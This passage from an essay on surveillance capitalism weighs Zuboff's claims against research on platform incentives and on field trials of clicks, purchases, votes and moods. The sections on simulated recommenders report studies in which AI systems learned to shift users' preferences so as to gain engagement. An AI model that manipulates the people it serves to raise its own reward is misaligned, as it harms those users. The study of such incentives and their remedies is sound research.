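The formula applies to quantities such as minutes of use. Shmueli and Tafti leave yes-or-no outcomes to later research, but a small example shows how accuracy and results can conflict when the outcome is whether someone buys.

A platform has 100 users. Fifty of them each have a 0.7 probability of buying a product, and the platform predicts that they will buy. The other fifty each have a 0.3 probability, and the platform predicts that they won't. Without any intervention, the expected number of sales is 35 + 15 = 50. The platform makes 30 errors on average, because 15 predicted buyers don't buy and 15 predicted non-buyers do.

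| What the platform does | Probabilities of buying | Expected sales | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.7 and 0.3 | 50 | 30 |
| Pushes each group towards its prediction | 0.9 and 0.1 | 50 | 10 |
| Pushes both groups towards buying | 0.9 and 0.5 | 70 | 30 |

Pushing the groups apart removes two thirds of the errors but doesn't increase total sales, because the ten sales gained in one group are lost in the other. Pushing both groups up adds 20 sales but doesn't change the number of errors. The platform should choose the first intervention if the business customer rewards accuracy, and the second if the customer pays a commission.

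A careless customer might still pay for the first. If a shop looks only at the fifty predicted buyers, it will see their purchases rise from 35 to 45 and may conclude that the platform has become very good at finding customers. It would have to count sales in the other group to notice that it had gained nothing.

Large business customers seldom need the certainty about individuals that Zuboff assumes they will pay for. If a shop advertises to 100,000 people, each with a 2% chance of buying, it can expect about 2,000 sales, typically give or take about 45. It doesn't matter much which people buy. The click auctions described earlier likewise depend on getting the average click rate right, not on knowing what each user will do. Most advertisers presumably prefer a higher rate to a more certain one, so the results incentive is probably the stronger reason for platforms to change behaviour.

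### Systems that maximise clicks

A recommender system, the software that chooses which videos or posts to show someone, can change behaviour without any separate intervention. If it predicts that a visitor will like a video and puts the video at the top of the page, the visitor becomes more likely to watch it. A traffic forecast can instead make itself wrong, because drivers who hear that a road is clear may fill it. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) distinguish between predicting well by learning what people are like now and predicting well by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. To separate the two, they compare a new model's error on people as they were before its release with its error on people who have responded to it.

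This makes it hard for a company to judge its own model. If the company keeps retraining the model on behaviour that the model has influenced, it can reach a point where retraining no longer changes the model, even though another model might do better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks that steering is already happening on a large scale. In his essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he argues that social media algorithms designed to maximise clicks will learn to manipulate people into clicking more predictably, but he says only that this "may be contributing" to polarisation. He made stronger claims in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, claiming that people with more extreme political views are easier to predict and listing the resurgence of fascism among the consequences of these systems.

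In this argument, a system that maximises clicks gains from predictable users only if they predictably click. A person who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable but earns the platform nothing. Suppose a user wants football on some days and cooking on others, and the platform can't tell which. If it can show only one of them, the user will click about half the time. If the same user comes to want football every day, the platform can get a click every time.

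In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, the original poster accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change users' preferences. They doubted that current systems did, because changing what someone wants is hard and might gain very little compared with showing them what they already like. Introducing a viewer to a new YouTube channel may also lead to many more clicks without changing the viewer's tastes. A later commenter proposed a useful test, which is whether training would still favour extreme political content if it did not make anyone more predictable. It probably would, because extreme content also attracts clicks immediately. In that case, Russell would be wrong about what causes the feeds that worry him, though the feeds would be real.

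### Simulated users whose tastes change

Researchers have mostly studied Russell's mechanism in simulations, where they know what the users want. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) examined when a system would learn to get better results by changing its users. They point out that an incentive to do this may exist without having any effect. If a system learns only from the next click, it can't learn that today's recommendation affects next month's clicks.

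In their simplest test, a program predicts two random quantities that both average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if the program guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes easier to predict next time. Programs trained in the ordinary way almost never exploited this. The researchers then trained many copies at once and repeatedly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. These programs often learned to make a bad guess now to make a later one easier, although the measure of success hadn't changed.

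They found something similar with a toy news recommender. Reading about a topic always increased the simulated users' interest in it, and users who disliked the top article became less likely to return. When the researchers selected among copies of the recommender, accuracy rose faster, but users' interests changed faster and further. The audience usually ended up with only one type of user. At a given level of accuracy, selection increased these changes if the recommender was more than 60% accurate and reduced them if it was less accurate.

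The researchers built the changes in interest into the simulation, so it can't show that real news readers respond this way, but it does show that a harmless-looking change in training can make the problem worse. A company that tries many versions of its recommender and keeps those with the best month-end figures selects in much the same way, even if nobody there intends to change anyone's tastes.

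Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022) tested Russell's idea more directly in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They represented tastes as directions on a circle, and all their simulated users started near 130 degrees. Users with tastes around 80 or 270 degrees chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. Users also tended to adopt tastes they expected the recommender to satisfy.

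One recommender maximised immediate engagement and another maximised engagement over a longer period. The long-term recommender scored higher for engagement, 7.49 against 5.71, and moved users' tastes much further from where they had started. When the same recommendations were judged by users' original tastes, the short-term recommender scored 1.99 and the long-term one −0.08, so users of the long-term recommender were choosing things that would have been worth nothing to them at the start.

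Carroll and colleagues could largely prevent this by penalising the long-term recommender for moving users away from their original tastes, or from the tastes they would have developed if shown random content. Its score judged by users' original tastes rose to 6.21, but its engagement score fell by about 30%, to 5.28. A company that earns money from engagement would need some other reason to accept that loss.

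*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) reports a comparable result, in which a standard learning algorithm learned to alter simulated users' preferences for media content. But such simulations need assumptions about how content changes people, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting where the recommender would act on its incentive. They wrote in 2022 that the extent of harmful influence in practice "has yet to be measured".

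Other researchers have asked how to remove the incentive. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) explains that the incentive to control a user's opinions exists only if the content influences those opinions and the changed opinions influence the clicks that earn the reward. *Agent Incentives* (2021) turns this into a general test using a diagram of causes and effects. A system can have an incentive to control something only if it lies on a path from the system's decision to its reward.

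The suggested remedy is to break the second link by rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. Changing the user's mind would then not increase its reward. But *Discovering Agents* (2022) points out that companies usually build such a model from past clicks, and some people will have made those clicks after recommendations had already influenced them. The predictions may then include the extra clicks that come from changing people's minds, and the system may again have an incentive to change them.

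### Products that look better than they are

Economists have studied a different way data might help a platform mislead people. In *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2025) cite Zuboff but think her argument doesn't explain when a platform would prefer to lead people to worse products, since it might also change their behaviour by leading them to better ones.

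In their model, a platform offers a user one product at a time, and each product is either good or worthless. The user learns from experience, since only worthless products disappoint, and they all do eventually. But some worthless products are "glossy", meaning their faults stay hidden for a while. For instance, a mobile game may have beautiful graphics and let new players win easily before it starts prompting them to pay.

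The platform always charges the most that the user will pay, which is proportional to how likely the user thinks the product is to be good. If the user puts that chance at 50%, a product that would be worth a dollar a month if it were good costs 50 cents a month. Suppose one worthless product in five is glossy, and the other worthless ones each have a 50% chance of disappointing the user in any month. After a month without disappointment, the user raises the estimate to 62.5%, and after two months to about 71%. The user will then pay about 71 cents a month for a product that may be worthless.

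Before it has much data, the platform knows no more than the user. Once it has watched similar people, it can tell which products are glossy and so won't disappoint the user for some time. It can count on charging 62.5 cents for a glossy product in the second month. A product without gloss is more likely to be good, but it might disappoint the user in the first month and become unsellable, so on average it would bring in only about 49 cents in the second month. If the gloss lasts long enough, the platform earns more from the glossy product, which it knows is worthless.

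Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the result depends on how long the gloss lasts. If it wears off quickly, the platform steers users away from glossy products, and both sides gain from its knowledge. If it lasts a long time, the platform makes more money and users are worse off. In that case, a wider choice can also harm users when they know little about the products to begin with. If one product in ten is glossy, as in the example above, the chance that a platform has at least one to exploit rises from 41% with five products to 88% with twenty.

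Users in the model know that glossy products exist and adjust their estimates sensibly. Their one mistake is not realising that the platform can recognise gloss and chooses its offers accordingly. If they realised this, they could treat any unexpected offer as a sign of manipulation, and the platform could not use what it knew. This assumption about users seems to fit how many people treat an app store, though perhaps not people who have learned to distrust one.

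Acemoglu and colleagues' model gives Zuboff's worry a clearer economic basis than the prediction imperative does. In it, the platform profits by selling people things they overvalue, not by making them more predictable. But the researchers don't estimate how long gloss lasts for any actual product, so they can't say how often the harmful case occurs.

### When changing behaviour does not pay

Whether any of these incentives is strong enough to matter depends on the business customer, the users, the competition and the cost.

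If a shop pays only for incremental sales, meaning those that would not have happened otherwise, it will pay nothing for pushing the hundred shoppers apart, but it will pay for the 20 extra sales from pushing both groups up. This contract removes the seller's incentive to change behaviour for the sake of accuracy, but strengthens its incentive to change behaviour to increase sales. It gives advertisers better value but does not protect users.

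Intervening also costs money. If the platform earns a commission of $5 a sale, the 20 extra sales bring in $100, so pushing all 100 shoppers is worthwhile only if it costs less than $1 each. Sending a notification costs a tiny fraction of that. Discounts, rewards, extra staff and lawsuits cost more.

Users may also leave. Suppose the same hundred people shop every month, and pushing them to buy raises monthly sales from 50 items to 70 at first but drives away a tenth of the remaining shoppers each month. By the fifth month, the platform would be selling about 46 items. After eight months it would have sold 399, compared with 400 if it had left everyone alone. A platform that expects to be in business for years therefore has a reason to push users less than one whose managers need good results this quarter.

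People can also stay on a platform and resist its influence. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher, 2025) models users who deliberately ignore some recommendations to keep their opinions from drifting too far. Under some conditions they prefer this even though they consume less content, and the platform loses some of the engagement it sought. But users can resist only the influence they notice, and a polished product can hide its faults for a time.

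The effect of competition between platforms is harder to predict. Zuboff thinks competition forces companies to intervene in people's behaviour, because they compete to sell businesses more certain outcomes. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that new platforms might attract users by committing to behave better. Both could be right, since Zuboff is describing competition for business customers and Acemoglu and colleagues are describing competition for users. *A model of behavioral manipulation*, their summary of the same research for the Brookings Institution, says it is unclear whether competing platforms would manipulate people less. The answer may depend on whether users recognise the danger, because a platform can't attract users by avoiding a practice they haven't noticed.

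### What companies are known to do

The evidence from companies is strongest for retention. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a system that Pinterest, the image-sharing service, uses in several parts of its product. The system adjusts recommendations to account for their later effects, such as whether people go on to use the service more deeply or explore beyond their established interests. In controlled tests, Pinterest found that this improved its measures of engagement and retention.

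Pinterest is therefore deliberately changing what people do, and it aims to affect more than their next click. Encouraging people to take up new interests makes much more sense as a way to give them more reasons to come back than as a way to make them more predictable.

Shmueli and Tafti point out that Facebook has used reinforcement learning to decide when to send notifications, and other large platforms use it for recommendations. These systems could in principle learn to change people's tastes, as the simulated ones did, but using the same kind of method doesn't show that they have. The evidence that companies have acted on the accuracy incentive is weaker still, since the insurance scheme is fictitious and Pasquale was describing a temptation, not something he had found Facebook doing.

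A company can also change behaviour without meaning to. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment on a platform that ran a temporary campaign for a social good. The campaign changed what people did on the platform, and the recommender learned from their new behaviour, then showed them more engaging content. They were still using the platform more after the campaign ended.

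## How platforms steer behaviour and how large the measured effects are

### Tuning, herding and conditioning

Zuboff sorts the ways of changing behaviour into tuning, herding and conditioning. Tuning places a small cue at the time and place where it is most likely to work, like a "buy" button that appears at the end of a run. Many economists would call this a nudge. Herding arranges a person's surroundings so that some actions become easy and others difficult or impossible, as when a company shuts off a late payer's car engine. Conditioning rewards some behaviour and ignores or punishes the rest, as the psychologist B. F. Skinner did with pigeons.

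Most of Zuboff's evidence for these techniques comes from what practitioners told her. In *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action*, a software engineer describes "data pellets" that his company uses to select good behaviours, a phrase that recalls Skinner's food rewards. Another practitioner says of herding, "We can engineer the context around a particular behavior". The categories overlap, since Zuboff writes that the drugstore chain's data scientist designs "automated digital reinforcers" to tune customers, but reinforcers belong to conditioning.

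With his figure of five per cent, he was at least describing the right quantity, the incremental effect: people who did something they would not otherwise have done. In a chain with a million loyalty-card holders, that would be 50,000 people. He offered no comparison to support the figure, and few published experiments on purchases or votes have found an effect close to that size.

Zuboff's best-known case of herding is Pokémon Go, a phone game released in 2016 by Niantic, a company that began inside Google. Players walk through real streets to catch creatures that appear on their screens. Restaurants and shops could pay to become sponsored locations, where players would find useful items or contests. TechCrunch reported in 2017 that sponsors paid up to 50 cents per visitor and had received 500 million visits by Niantic's count. This fits the idea of a behavioural futures market unusually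 well, because the businesses paid for each person who came.

But the count includes people who would have walked past the restaurant, or eaten there, without the game. Katherine Howe and colleagues (2016) came closer to measuring the game's own effect. Their study in the medical journal *BMJ* compared the step counts of young American players and non-players before and after the players installed the game. Players walked 955 extra steps a day in the first week, but the increase had gone by the sixth. The study did not measure how many extra meals the sponsors sold.

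Car insurance offers better evidence of conditioning. Zuboff's account includes "behavioral underwriting", in which an insurer sets the premium partly by how a customer drives. Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman (2021) studied an American insurer whose customers could accept temporary tracking in return for a possible discount. They estimated that drivers who accepted became 30% safer while monitored. These drivers knew about the tracking, and it probably worked because they knew, whereas Zuboff maintains that companies modify behaviour "always outside the awareness of its human targets".

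### Clicks and performative power

Computer scientists have proposed a general measure of how far a company can steer people. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define it as follows:

P = max over f of (1/N) × Σ E[distance(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here z(u) is what participant u does now, and z_f(u) is what the same participant would do if the company switched to algorithm f. The formula averages the distance between the two over chance (the E) and over all N participants, then uses the algorithm that would change behaviour most. The investigator chooses which behaviour to count and which algorithms to consider.

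For example, a video platform might have three viewers. A new algorithm would lead one to watch ten more minutes of football a week, lead another to watch ten fewer, and leave the third unaffected. The average effect is zero. The distances are 10, 10 and 0, so if no other algorithm would produce a larger average distance, the platform's performative power is about 6.7 minutes per viewer per week.

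Nobody can observe the same viewer under both algorithms at once, so investigators usually have to compare the averages of two groups, where changes in opposite directions cancel out. The platform may also have stronger options than the one they tested. Such an experiment therefore gives a lower bound on performative power.

Hardt and colleagues also connect performative power, P, to the prediction imperative. They prove that a company that steers people can cut its prediction error by at most 4LP more than one that only learns about them, where L is how sharply the error responds to changes in people's data. A company with little performative power therefore gains little accuracy by trying to steer. In their simplified market model, a monopolist has the most power when it can personalise its decisions, while two companies offering perfect substitutes have none. Zuboff's argument that competition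 pushes companies to intervene therefore depends on users being unable to switch easily.

Their one numerical example uses a study of search advertising by Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam (2015), which compared advertisements that had narrowly won the top slot with ones that had narrowly missed it. Advertisements in the second slot got about 0.0233 clicks per display, and moving to the top slot added 0.0048, an increase of 21%. Over 1,000 displays, that raises the number of clicks from roughly 23 to 28. The search engine's performative power over these clicks is at least 0.0048.

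Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured how the arrangement of ordinary search results affects clicks, without Google's cooperation. Their browser extension chose an arrangement at random for each search and applied it in about 40 milliseconds, before the user saw the page. Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 volunteers made about 57,000 clicks with the extension, nearly all on Google.

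The top result received 43% of clicks when the extension left the page unchanged and 24% when the extension swapped it with the second result. Moving it to third place reduced its clicks by more than half. Whichever result came first got the most clicks on average, but Google's original top result got more clicks in first place than the alternatives did, so users were responding to relevance as well as position.

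The researchers designed the experiment with a competition case in mind, in which the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for demoting rival shopping-comparison services and giving its own a prominent box. On searches where Google showed such a box, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues estimated that adding advertisements and boxes while moving the top result down one place would reduce that result's clicks by 66%. This estimate is less certain than the others because only 3.2% of the clicks came from such searches. The researchers had also contacted the volunteers personally, but the main result probably isn't peculiar to them, because the Commission had reported a similar loss for a two-place drop in Britain.

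These effects are very large and matter a great deal to the websites that lose traffic. Whether they matter to the person searching depends on how good the other link was. Hardt and colleagues warn that showing performative power does not by itself establish harm.

### Purchases

A search engine can also redirect a click without changing what anyone buys. Most people who search for "eBay", for example, already intend to go there. In 2012, eBay stopped paying Microsoft's and Yahoo's search engines for advertisements that appeared when people searched for its name. The economists Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis (2015), who worked on the tests at eBay, report that 99.5% of the lost clicks came back through the free results.

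eBay then switched off its other Google search advertisements for 60 days in a random selection of American regions. Sales fell so little that the economists couldn't distinguish the change from zero. Their best estimate was that eBay had been losing 63 cents of every dollar it spent on these advertisements. A simple comparison of spending and sales had suggested a return of more than 4,000%, because the advertisements appeared most often when people were already shopping. They did win over some new and infrequent customers, but most of the money went on clicks by regular ones.

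Few companies are as well known as eBay, and the research on Meta's off-site data described earlier found that advertising on Meta's platforms brings in customers. *Close Enough?* (Brett Gordon, Robert Moakler and Florian Zettelmeyer, 2023) gives the broadest view, covering 663 randomised trials of advertising on Facebook. In the median trial, the advertisements increased early steps such as viewing a web page by 29%, but increased purchases and other outcomes close to a sale by only 5%.

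A 5% increase in buyers is much less than the drugstore scientist's five per cent of people, which would be fifty extra buyers per thousand. If 2% of people would have bought the shoes anyway, a 5% increase raises that to 2.1%, or one extra buyer per thousand.

The effect of an advertisement is also hard to detect. Suppose a company shows an advertisement to 100,000 people and withholds it from another 100,000. It can expect 2,100 sales in the first group and 2,000 in the second, but chance alone typically produces a gap of about 63 sales between groups of this size. The trial could therefore easily miss an effect that was worth paying for.

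Companies might sell more by fitting the message to the person. Sandra Matz, Michal Kosinski and colleagues (2017) used Facebook "likes" to find women who were probably extraverted or introverted, and showed them advertisements for a beauty retailer. The version for extraverts had the slogan "Dance like no one's watching (but they totally are)", and the version for introverts was quieter. The advertisements reached about 3.1 million people, who were 1.54 times as likely to buy when the version matched their personality. But there were only 390 purchases, roughly 15 per 100,000 people when the version matched and 10 per 100,000 when it didn't.

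Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson (2018) objected that the researchers had not controlled who saw which version. Facebook's software shows each advertisement to the users it predicts will respond, so even among extraverts the two slogans may have reached different kinds of people. Matz and her colleagues replied that this was highly unlikely to explain their results. They may be right, but the trial did not assign users to the slogans at random, which would have settled the question. A review, *Data-Driven Computational Social Network Science*, nevertheless calls psychological targeting "an efficient means to influence decision making".

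### Votes

Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that worked on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, promised to do the same for elections. Facebook estimated that the firm had obtained data on up to 87 million users through a personality quiz that also collected information about quiz-takers' friends. This became a worldwide scandal in 2018.

Britain's data protection regulator reported in 2020 that Cambridge Analytica had mostly used well-known methods and commonly available technology. Its personality models had some success with the people whose data had trained them but were probably much less accurate for anyone else, and some of its own staff doubted its sales claims. Zuboff also writes that the company used methods that were standard by then. She takes this as a sign of how dangerous the standard methods are, while the regulator's findings suggest that the company was ordinary.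 No measurement of how many votes the company changed emerged from the scandal or the investigation.

The best measurement of a platform's effect on voting comes from a Facebook experiment. On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, about 60 million American adults saw a box at the top of their News Feed, the main list of friends' posts. The box had a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button and up to six pictures of friends who had already clicked it. About 611,000 other users saw the box without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no box. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, checked 6.3 million of these users against public voting records.

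Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the box with friends' pictures than among people who saw nothing. This is about one extra voter for every 260 people, though allowing for the margin of error, the difference could be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.72 points. The box without pictures had no measurable effect on turnout. Adding the pictures also raised the share of people who clicked the "I Voted" button, which told their friends they had voted, from 17.96% to 20.04%. This increase was about five times as large as the increase in turnout.

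Bond and colleagues estimated that the message produced 60,000 votes directly and another 280,000 through close friends of those who saw it, together about 0.14% of the voting-age population. The 280,000 figure is less certain because it depends on an estimate that each close friend who saw the message raised a user's chance of voting by 0.224 percentage points, and the researchers' simulations often produced values up to 0.174 by chance.

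Facebook repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election. Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, found that turnout was 74.08% among people assigned to receive the messages and 73.91% among people who were not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After they adjusted for whether people had voted in 2010, the effect was 0.24 percentage points, which was unlikely to be due to chance. They estimated that the messages produced 270,000 additional votes, two thirds of them from friends of the people who received the messages.

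Small effects like these can decide a close election if the platform applies them to one side. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000 by 537 votes. Suppose a state has two million Facebook users, split evenly between two parties. A message shown only to one party's supporters would bring out about 3,900 extra voters for that party, while showing it to everyone would add about the same number to each side and leave the margin unchanged. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain called this selective use "digital gerrymandering" in 2014. Facebook wasn't doing this in the two experiments, because the users who received no message were chosen at random.

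An advertising campaign has since deliberately tried something similar. Minali Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) followed two million American voters during the 2020 election, most of whom received eight months of social media advertisements against Trump, at a cost of $8.9 million. The advertisements had no measurable effect on average turnout, but they seem to have raised it by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Joe Biden and lowered it by 0.3 points among people who leaned towards Trump. The margins of error are wide, and the difference between the two groups is only just statistically significant. If the effects are real, eight months of advertisements changed turnout by roughly as much as Facebook's box did in a day, at almost no cost to Facebook.

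Such reminders look far more powerful in surveys. In the more recent trial *The Platform Messaging Effect (PME)*, people used a simulated Facebook, and some saw reminders about a special election in their state. The number who had heard of the election rose from 55 to 131 among 267 people who saw the reminders, and from 44 to 50 in a comparison group of the same size. At the start, 146 people in the comparison group said they would vote in this election, though only 44 people in the group had heard of it, which is a good reason to prefer voting records to stated intentions.

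### Moods and beliefs

In the other famous Facebook experiment, which concerned emotions, the company altered the News Feeds of randomly chosen users for one week in January 2012. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, report that 689,003 people took part without knowing it. Facebook hid some posts containing positive words from one group and some containing negative words from another. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden each time a user viewed the feed. For two comparison groups, Facebook hid a similar number of posts at random.

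People who saw fewer positive posts used one fewer positive word per thousand words they wrote, and slightly more negative words. People who saw fewer negative posts did the reverse. Participants wrote only about 200 words each that week, so at that rate the average person would take five weeks to write one fewer positive word.

The largest effects were 0.02 standard deviations, where a standard deviation is the typical difference between one person and the average. The researchers argued that even their smallest effect, 0.001, would amount to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook. This is correct, but a large total doesn't make the change more noticeable to each person. The total matters more for elections, where one vote can decide the result, than for moods.

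Zuboff quotes the researchers' conclusion that people came to feel the same emotions as their friends "without their awareness". But the experiment measured words, and someone may write less cheerfully to fit in with gloomy friends without feeling any worse. The effect on how much people wrote was larger, with users who saw fewer positive posts writing 3.3% fewer words in total. A company that makes money from users' attention would care more about this effect.

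The objection that most damaged Facebook was about consent. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, Verma, editor of the journal that had published the experiment, noted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the federal rules on research with human subjects. He was still concerned that people had not been properly asked for consent or given a chance to opt out.

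In 2020 Meta let outside academics run larger experiments on political beliefs. For three months around the presidential election, Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual algorithmic feed with a chronological one for a random selection of consenting Facebook and Instagram users. Those users spent much less time on the platforms and saw different content, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. In a companion study, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023) showed about 23,000 Facebook users roughly a third fewer posts from politically like-minded sources, and their attitudes did not measurably change either. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2025) removed political advertisements for six weeks and found no detectable effect on knowledge, polarisation or turnout.

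These results are strong evidence against the idea that an algorithm can transform someone's politics within a few months, but they leave room for smaller effects. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out changes of 0.12 standard deviations or more, which is six times the size of the largest effects in the emotion experiment. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency measures against unreliable news around the election, so the algorithm used for comparison differed somewhat from the one Meta normally ran.

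Later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find changes in beliefs. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to rerank the feeds of 1,256 users for ten days during the 2024 campaign. The extension used a language model to identify posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic principles, then moved them down for some users and up for others. Users who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and users who saw more felt about two points colder. The shift was small, but it came from briefly reranking one kind of post. The Meta experiments had changed the order or sources of the whole feed, which may have mixed helpful and harmful changes.

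Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned almost 5,000 American users of X to either the chronological or the algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved towards conservative positions on several issues, but those switched the other way did not move back. The researchers found that the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and that users kept following them after it was switched off. If this happens on other platforms, experiments that switch an algorithm off, as Meta's did, will miss some of its initial effects.

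### Whether the trials overstate or understate the power of platforms

The measured effects are largest for actions that cost people least.

| Outcome | What changed | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | Google's top result moves down one place | Its share of clicks falls from 43% to 24% |
| Purchases | People see a Facebook advertisement (median trial) | Sales and similar outcomes rise by 5%, for example from 2% to 2.1% of people |
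| Votes | Facebook shows a voting message with friends' pictures | Turnout rises by 0.39 percentage points |
| Beliefs | Hostile political posts on X move down or up for ten days | Feelings towards the other party change by about 2 points out of 100 |

Clicking a different link takes little effort, and most people have no strong opinion about which link they want. Buying shoes costs money, and voting takes time. Political loyalties usually rest on years of experience, so a week of altered posts may do little to change them. The rows use different scales and can't be compared exactly, but evidence about clicks is a poor guide to purchases or votes.

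Some critics think Zuboff takes the platforms' claims about their persuasive power at face value. Cory Doctorow argued this in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020), pointing out that companies that sell persuasion have a strong incentive to exaggerate how well it works. There is some evidence for his view. Facebook admitted in 2016 that it had overstated the average time people spent watching video advertisements. In the 663 Facebook trials, a sophisticated method without random assignment estimated a median increase of 24% in outcomes close to a sale, while the randomised results showed 5%. A platform can therefore mislead advertisers without lying, because ordinary measurement methods overstate the effects of its advertisements.

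Zuboff's defenders can reply that the trials are too short and test only one change at a time. Good evidence supports the first point. Jason Huang, David Reiley and Nickolai Riabov (2018) varied the number of advertisements that almost 35 million listeners heard on Pandora, a music service, and kept each person in the same group for 21 months. More advertisements drove listeners away, and the full effect was three times what a one-month trial would have shown. But the extra walking in Pokémon Go disappeared within six weeks, so a small effect will not necessarily grow.

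Trials can also miss influence that passes from one person to another. Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014), in *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, found that rain in one city made Facebook users' posts gloomier and also affected the posts of their friends in cities where it was dry. For every person the rain affected directly, it changed the posts of one or two others. When a platform treats one user and uses an untreated friend as the comparison, some of the effect may reach the friend, which would make the measured difference between them too small.

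It is harder to test whether many small influences add up, but one way is to remove them all at once. Allcott and colleagues (2024) paid thousands of people to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 election and found little or no effect on polarisation or turnout. This is strong evidence against a large combined effect over six weeks, but it may miss effects that built up during the participants' earlier years on the platforms or that still reached them through friends who stayed.

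Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2024) report that Facebook has kept a random 0.5% of its users free of advertisements since 2013. They used this group to study how much people value the service with and without advertising. With purchase records for these users and for users who see advertisements, Facebook could find out whether years of advertisements change what people buy.

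## What instrumentarian power is and whether the argument for it holds

Instrumentarian power is Zuboff's name for the power that companies gain by recording, predicting and steering behaviour. She defines it as the instrumentation and instrumentalisation of human behaviour in order to modify, predict, monetise and control it. The definition sets no minimum for how much behaviour has to change, so the small effects in most trials don't refute it. But Zuboff also thinks that the aim of this power is certainty and that it is gradually replacing people's own decisions with automatic responses. The trials are relevant to that claim.

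### Instrumentation, instrumentalisation and Big Other

Instrumentation is the equipment, such as phones, watches, cars, speakers and software, that records what people do, computes what they will probably do next and acts on the result. In her 2020 book chapter *Caveat Usor*, Zuboff borrows data scientists' distinction between monitoring and actuation. Operators who know a machine well enough can control it from a distance, and she thinks companies now treat people the same way. For example, a phone that logs a run monitors the runner, and a "buy" button that appears at the finish is an attempt at actuation.

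Instrumentalisation means treating people as a means to other people's commercial ends. Equipment that senses and acts doesn't have to be used this way. A watch that detects a fall and calls an ambulance serves its wearer. Zuboff says that while Google used its search logs only to improve the search engine, users were "ends-in-themselves". The phrase comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that nobody may treat a person merely as a means. The word "merely" allows for cases like that of a bus passenger, who uses the driver as a means of getting to work but does the driver no wrong, because the driver took the job knowingly and can leave it. Whether a runner with a free app is in a similar position to the driver depends on what the runner knows and could refuse, so Zuboff's definition already contains a moral judgement.

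Zuboff calls all this equipment together Big Other, a play on George Orwell's Big Brother. *All-seeing glass eye*, an excerpt from her 2019 book, describes it as a "sensate, computational, connected puppet", with surveillance capitalism as the puppet master. Unlike Big Brother, she argues, Big Other has no leader or party behind it for people to love or fear.

Zuboff thinks Big Other is also spreading into older industries. In 2018 Jim Hackett, then chief executive of Ford, spoke of collecting data from the "100 million people" who sit in Ford's vehicles. Ford's lending business already knew what its borrowers earned, where they worked and whether they were married, and Hackett saw combining this with the vehicle data as "leverage".

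The name Big Other misleadingly suggests a single system, though. Google, Amazon, Ford and the insurers run separate systems and guard their data from one another, and nobody can direct all of them at one person. Zuboff could answer that these companies have different owners but share a way of seeing people. In that case Big Other is a useful label for a tendency, but a tendency can't know or want anything, so readers should take claims about what Big Other knows or wants as claims about particular companies.

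### The contrast with totalitarianism

Many critics call the power of Google and Facebook "digital totalitarianism". Zuboff admires these critics' resistance to the companies but rejects the comparison, because she thinks people watching for Big Brother will overlook a power that works differently.

| | Totalitarian power | Instrumentarian power |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Terror and murder | Cues, rewards and the arrangement of people's surroundings |
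| Aim | To possess society and remake its members | To produce behaviour that reliably earns money |
| Inner life | Demands sincere devotion | Measures feelings if they help prediction, but has no interest in what people believe |
| Ideology | A doctrine against which it judges everyone | No doctrine that people have to learn |
| Source | A political movement that takes over the economy | A market project that spreads through digital technology |

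Instrumentarian power, Zuboff writes, "arrives with a cappuccino, not a gun". She worries that people underestimate it for this reason.

The contrast is clearest on violence and weakest on the source of power. In a review republished by the tech-organising website Collective Action in Tech, the sociologist Nataliya Nedzhvetskaya reads the book as allowing either corporations or governments to hold the central knowledge. Zuboff discusses China's experiments with "social credit" as a state's use of instrumentarian methods. The management scholar Ella Hafermalz (2021), in a review for the journal *M@n@gement*, doubts that the idea of a disinterested Big Other is consistent with governments using the technology to control their populations.

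If a state can use instrumentarian power, then that power came from the market but doesn't depend on it. A state can also back its cues with force. Someone who ignores an advertisement loses nothing, but Chinese courts can stop people who ignore their judgments from buying plane tickets.

### Radical indifference and its origin in Skinner

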